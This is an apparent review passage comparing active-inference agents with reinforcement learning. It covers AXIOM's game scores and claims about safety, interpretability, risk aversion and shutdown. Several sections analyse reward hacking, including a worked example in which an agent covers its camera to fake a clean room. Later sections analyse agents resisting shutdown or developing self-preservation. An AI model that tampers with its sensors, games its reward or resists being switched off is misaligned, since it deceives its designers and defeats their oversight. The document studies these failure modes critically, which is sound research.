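| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

In the AXIOM paper's figures, AXIOM does worse than both baselines in Cross and Drive, matches the better baseline in Aviate and Jump, and beats both in the other six games, with very large leads in Gold and Hunt. These results contradict the paper's claim that AXIOM does at least as well as both baselines in every game.

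Curiosity does not explain these results, because AXIOM averaged higher without the information term in eight of the ten games, and that version beat both baselines in nine. Many of the differences between the two versions are small relative to the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are not. Heins and colleagues explain that the term draws the agent towards states that are informative but carry penalties. The term did help in Bounce, where the agent found rewards sooner. With only 10,000 steps, an agent has little time to make up for the steps it uses to explore.

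Removing the merging step lowered scores far more in the games where AXIOM had its largest leads. The score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, because merging lets the agent apply what it learned in one part of the screen to another. Built-in knowledge also helped, as the average score rose in nine of the ten games when the researchers hand-tuned the distance at which objects interact for each game.

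The games also suit AXIOM because they consist of single-coloured objects that move along continuous paths and interact only occasionally, which matches the assumptions built into AXIOM before it starts to play. BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn such regularities from data, and they improved with more steps in the games where they seemed no better than chance after 10,000. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these core assumptions rather than having the system discover them. AXIOM is therefore good evidence that the right assumptions about objects can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. An RL agent given the same model could plan with it to maximise reward alone, as the version of AXIOM without the information term very nearly does.

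## Whether active-inference agents are safer or easier to interpret

Advocates of active inference claim that its agents are less likely to do harm and that people can more easily see why they act as they do. Either advantage would make such agents worth building even if they earned no more reward than other agents. So far, advocates have supported these claims mostly with arguments rather than experiments.

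### Goals without a reward

Reward hacking means scoring highly without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt could cover the camera. Everitt (2018) notes that critics often call RL inherently unsafe because of problems like this, and then proposes remedies.

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) contrasts agents that maximise an imperfect reward with active-inference agents, which try to keep their world predictable. Wen proposes a hierarchy of agents built from large language models, in which each agent stores its beliefs and preferences as sentences. Humans at the top pass preferences down, and a low-level agent's errors cannot spread without approval from a higher level. The paper contains no experiment, and Wen describes its predictions as hypothetical.

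Someone still has to specify the agent's preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, argue that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". In their experiment, agents crossed an empty 3-by-3 grid from one corner to the opposite one, learning what their moves did as they went. A "hard" preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a "soft" one spread it over several squares according to their distance from the goal. Some agents also had "goal shaping", a separate preference for each time step that marked out a route. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

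All the agents with hard preferences and goal shaping reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences and goal shaping learned more slowly and still failed occasionally. Without goal shaping, the success rate dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60 per cent in most episodes. But the agents without goal shaping learned more about the grid and discovered all six routes to the goal.

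RL designers face the same choices. Torresan and colleagues compare soft preferences to rewards that give frequent feedback, hard preferences to rewards that arrive only at the goal, and goal shaping to the RL technique of rewarding intermediate steps. The experiment had no RL agent and gave its active-inference agents no opportunity to cheat, so it does not measure reward hacking. But it shows that designers still face the design problem when they replace rewards with preferences. If a designer leaves something important out of C, the agent has no reason to protect it.

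### Tampering with the sensors

The cleaning robot shows what can go wrong when preferences are about observations. Suppose that cleaning works four times in five and that the camera then shows whether it worked. Covering the camera guarantees the observation "no dirt", so an agent that maximises ln C(o) covers it. If C(no dirt) = 0.9, an agent that minimises G cleans the room instead, because G is 0.044 for cleaning and 0.105 for covering the camera. The information about the room that the agent would lose by covering the camera outweighs the guaranteed observation.

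This protection disappears when the designer gives the agent a stronger preference for seeing a clean room, because the agent then gains more by covering the camera. If C(no dirt) is 0.99, G is 0.429 for cleaning and 0.010 for covering the camera, so the active-inference agent tampers too.

Writers on active inference have raised related worries. The online essay *Irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* considers whether evolution has tuned animals' preferences to keep them from hacking their own internal rewards. It doubts that this is enough, because people are often unsure what they feel and want, whereas active inference treats an agent's preferences as settled. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose hiding people's true preferences from the agent and giving them to a separate "gatekeeper" program, partly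 to guard against reward hacking. That protection would be unnecessary if active-inference agents were immune to reward hacking.

A designer can also define an agent's goals over hidden states, such as whether the room is clean, instead of over what the camera shows. *Refinement of active inference agency ontology* contrasts this approach with passing rewards to the agent as special observations. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by covering its camera, provided its model includes the fact that a covered camera gives no evidence about the room. If the model lacks that fact, the agent will infer from the covered camera that the room is clean. RL designers can likewise reward an agent for what it infers about the room, so the protection comes from defining the goal over hidden states and from the quality of the model.

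### Whether people can read the agent's beliefs

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, argue that, at one level, an explicit generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because people can inspect the agent's beliefs directly. All seven authors list an affiliation with the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops active-inference systems and paid for the paper's open-access publication. They also disclose that they contribute to a working group whose technical standards the paper suggests building on.

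The proposed mechanism is labelling. The tables of a small discrete model have labelled entries, so anyone who understands such models can look up the entries behind a decision. Albarracin and colleagues propose adding two levels above the one that chooses actions. The second level would take the first level's beliefs as data and model attention, and the third would track where that attention is. A language model would then describe the results in ordinary sentences. They did not build this system, but they cite an earlier model with a similar hierarchy that could generate reports of its emotional states.

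In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues call active inference a "recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". Users can write an agent's goals into its model, and any difference in behaviour between two agents comes from a difference in their models.

But these advantages come mostly from the explicit model, so active inference has them over model-free RL but not over RL agents that use the same model. An RL agent that planned with the same labelled tables and used ln C(o) as its reward would be just as easy to inspect. Its choices might be simpler to explain, because the explanation would involve only expected reward, not information gain. AXIOM's representation of objects is equally readable with and without its information term.

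It is also unclear how much of this readability remains in larger systems. Wen argues that in complex environments numerical preference tables are "no more transparent than neural network weights", which contradicts Albarracin and colleagues' case for explicit models. When agents learn their hidden states with neural networks, those states are unlabelled. In the dSprites task, for example, knowing the G-minimising agent's objective did not explain its failure, and Champion and colleagues needed further experiments to find the cause.

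A learned model can still be interpretable. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that combines parts of RL and active inference and needs no external reward. In two test environments, the agent used only the accuracy of its predictions to distinguish situations that produced the same observation. Its designers aimed for interpretability from the start, so the agent is evidence more for careful model design than for expected free energy.

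Wen suggests storing beliefs as sentences, which makes them easy to read but not necessarily accurate. Wen warns that a language model may learn to produce safe-sounding statements that have little to do with its behaviour. The spoken reports that Albarracin and colleagues propose have the same weakness, because a language model would produce them, and the paper classes language models as black boxes. Researchers would still need to check such statements against what the agent does.

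### One objective or separate parts

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that putting perception and action under one objective makes agents harder to understand. (The free energy principle is Friston's broader idea that anything that keeps itself intact can be described as minimising free energy.) When a prediction fails, the observation shows what the agent should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't show which action would have been best, so the agent has to learn by trial and error. One equation can cover both cases, but Byrnes argues that they need different algorithms.

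Byrnes also uses a thermostat to show how the language of prediction can make a system harder to understand. One can describe a thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. But if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts, it is easier to work out what happens by thinking of them as an ordinary control system.

Wishful thinking, which Byrnes raises in the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, matters more for safety. An agent that mixes beliefs with desires may come to believe whatever it wants to be true. Byrnes favours keeping them apart, as in some forms of model-based RL, where the world model learns only from its prediction errors and a separate critic learns to estimate reward.

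*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) agrees that designers almost always implement perception and action separately. It argues that studying the combined system is still useful, and compares this to two neural networks that train against each other, which researchers study both separately and as a pair.

The code for discrete active inference stores the agent's preferences, C, separately from the tables that predict what will happen, so an agent can revise its predictions without changing its preferences. The agents of Torresan and colleagues, for example, learned how their moves worked while C stayed fixed. Da Costa and colleagues also specify separate prediction and preference models, and require only that the two agree on what they share, such as how states produce observations. Wishful thinking is therefore much less of a problem for this code than for versions that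 plan with goals inside the predictive model. The separation also weakens the claim that active inference is unusually easy to interpret, because a world model with a separate table of preferences closely resembles the design that Byrnes recommends.

### Whether uncertainty makes an agent careful

Wen calls the drive to minimise surprise a form of "natural" risk aversion. Da Costa and colleagues claim that an agent minimising G avoids options that could bring a large loss, even when the average payoff is zero. They consider this important for uses such as robot-assisted surgery.

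The paper's example is a maze with four locations. One of the two top arms pays $1,000, the other costs $1,000, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. According to the paper, the active-inference agent visits the cue first and then collects the money. A reward maximiser has no reason to favour any first move. An agent that maximises reward plus information gain may gamble on one of the arms, since even a loss would reveal where the money is.

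The formula for G does not produce this difference. Up to a constant, the example's log preferences are 1,000 for the winning arm, −1,000 for the losing arm and 0 elsewhere. Visiting an arm without first checking the cue therefore has an average log preference of 0, the same as visiting the cue, and both moves reveal where the money is. G is equal for the two moves, so the agent has no reason to avoid the gamble. If the preferences are over observations, gambling scores better than staying in the middle for a single step, by an information gain of 0.693.

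The agent would avoid the gamble if its preferences weighted the loss more heavily than the gain, but a designer can weight a reward the same way. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a reward maximiser would behave exactly like their active-inference agent if the loss became $1,001 and staying in the middle cost $1. They object, correctly, that it is hard to choose these numbers in complex settings, but choosing the agent's preferences (C) is hard for the same reason.

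An information bonus can make an agent more careful when checking is safe, such as when it reads a sign before placing a bet. But checking is sometimes dangerous, and in two of AXIOM's games, seeking information led the agent towards penalties.

Torresan and colleagues found another way uncertainty can attract an agent. Agents without goal shaping came to rate some failing plans above successful ones because they had rarely tried the failing plans. The agents' objective measures how closely an agent's predicted location matches its preferred one, and a vague prediction matches a sharp preference better than a confident prediction of the wrong location does.

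Suppose C gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. For one time step, the divergence from C is 4.605 if the agent is certain it will be on a particular wrong square, but only 1.906 if it considers all nine squares equally likely. A familiar four-step route that passes through three wrong squares before reaching the goal has a total divergence of 13.9. An entirely unfamiliar four-step plan has a total of only 7.6, so the agent prefers it to the route it knows will work. Goal shaping solves the problem by making the squares along the route preferred as well.

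Another part of the agent's calculation penalises unfamiliar plans and partly offsets this effect. The agent also learns where a plan leads by trying it. Mistakes do little harm in an empty grid, but the same tendency could be dangerous where some mistakes are permanent.

Walters and colleagues suggest penalising information-seeking in safety-critical uses and encouraging it in fields such as research. They simulated a highway where gatekeepers switched cars between hand-set aggressive and defensive driving policies, and measured crashes, speed and defensive driving. When gatekeepers controlled all 12 cars under study, there were substantially fewer crashes than with aggressive driving alone, but more by the end than with constant defensive driving. The experiment does not compare active inference with RL, and its risk score omits the information term, leaving ordinary discounted expected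 utility. Kaufmann works at the company Primordia, and some of the authors are affiliated with the Gaia Protocol, one of the safety proposals that the paper says its framework could support.

### Learned preferences and shutdown

Torresan and colleagues note that active-inference agents generally cannot learn what to prefer, so designers have to set the preferences, C, in advance. Letting agents learn their preferences may not help, since the hole-seeking agents in FrozenLake came to prefer whatever they had often experienced.

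A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests instead recording how often people take various actions and reach various outcomes in some area of work, then training an agent to reproduce that distribution. An agent told to end hunger might choose a drastic method, but it would have a reason not to if it also had to match how people normally act. Byrnes replies that many important human actions, such as deciding what to think about, do not appear in the data. An agent that invents something new must also go beyond what people have done.

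Another worry is that active-inference agents will resist being switched off. Whether an agent does so depends on what it prefers, how far ahead it plans and what it expects to happen when it is off. Albarracin and colleagues write that one can always describe agents that survive as minimising free energy, but that description does not give every agent a goal of surviving.

The information term can still make shutdown harder to arrange. The earlier sign example shows this if "dark" is replaced with "switched off" and staying on lets the agent read the sign. A reward maximiser then accepts shutdown when C(off) is above one third, but an agent minimising G accepts it only above one half, because an agent that is off learns nothing. A designer could raise C(off) further, but an agent with a strong enough preference for being off would switch itself off when people wanted it to work.

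Wen claims that minimising surprise makes agents more responsive to correction, but also expects self-preservation to emerge in a population of competing agents. Wen advises researchers to watch for survival strategies among obsolete agents that face removal. Roman Leventov, who has written about active inference and AI safety, thinks it is far from obvious that active-inference agents would accept correction, even in principle. Wen proposes measuring how well agents respond to human feedback during a task and how far they drift from their original constraints. Wen also invites other researchers to compare active inference with RL on shared safety measures.
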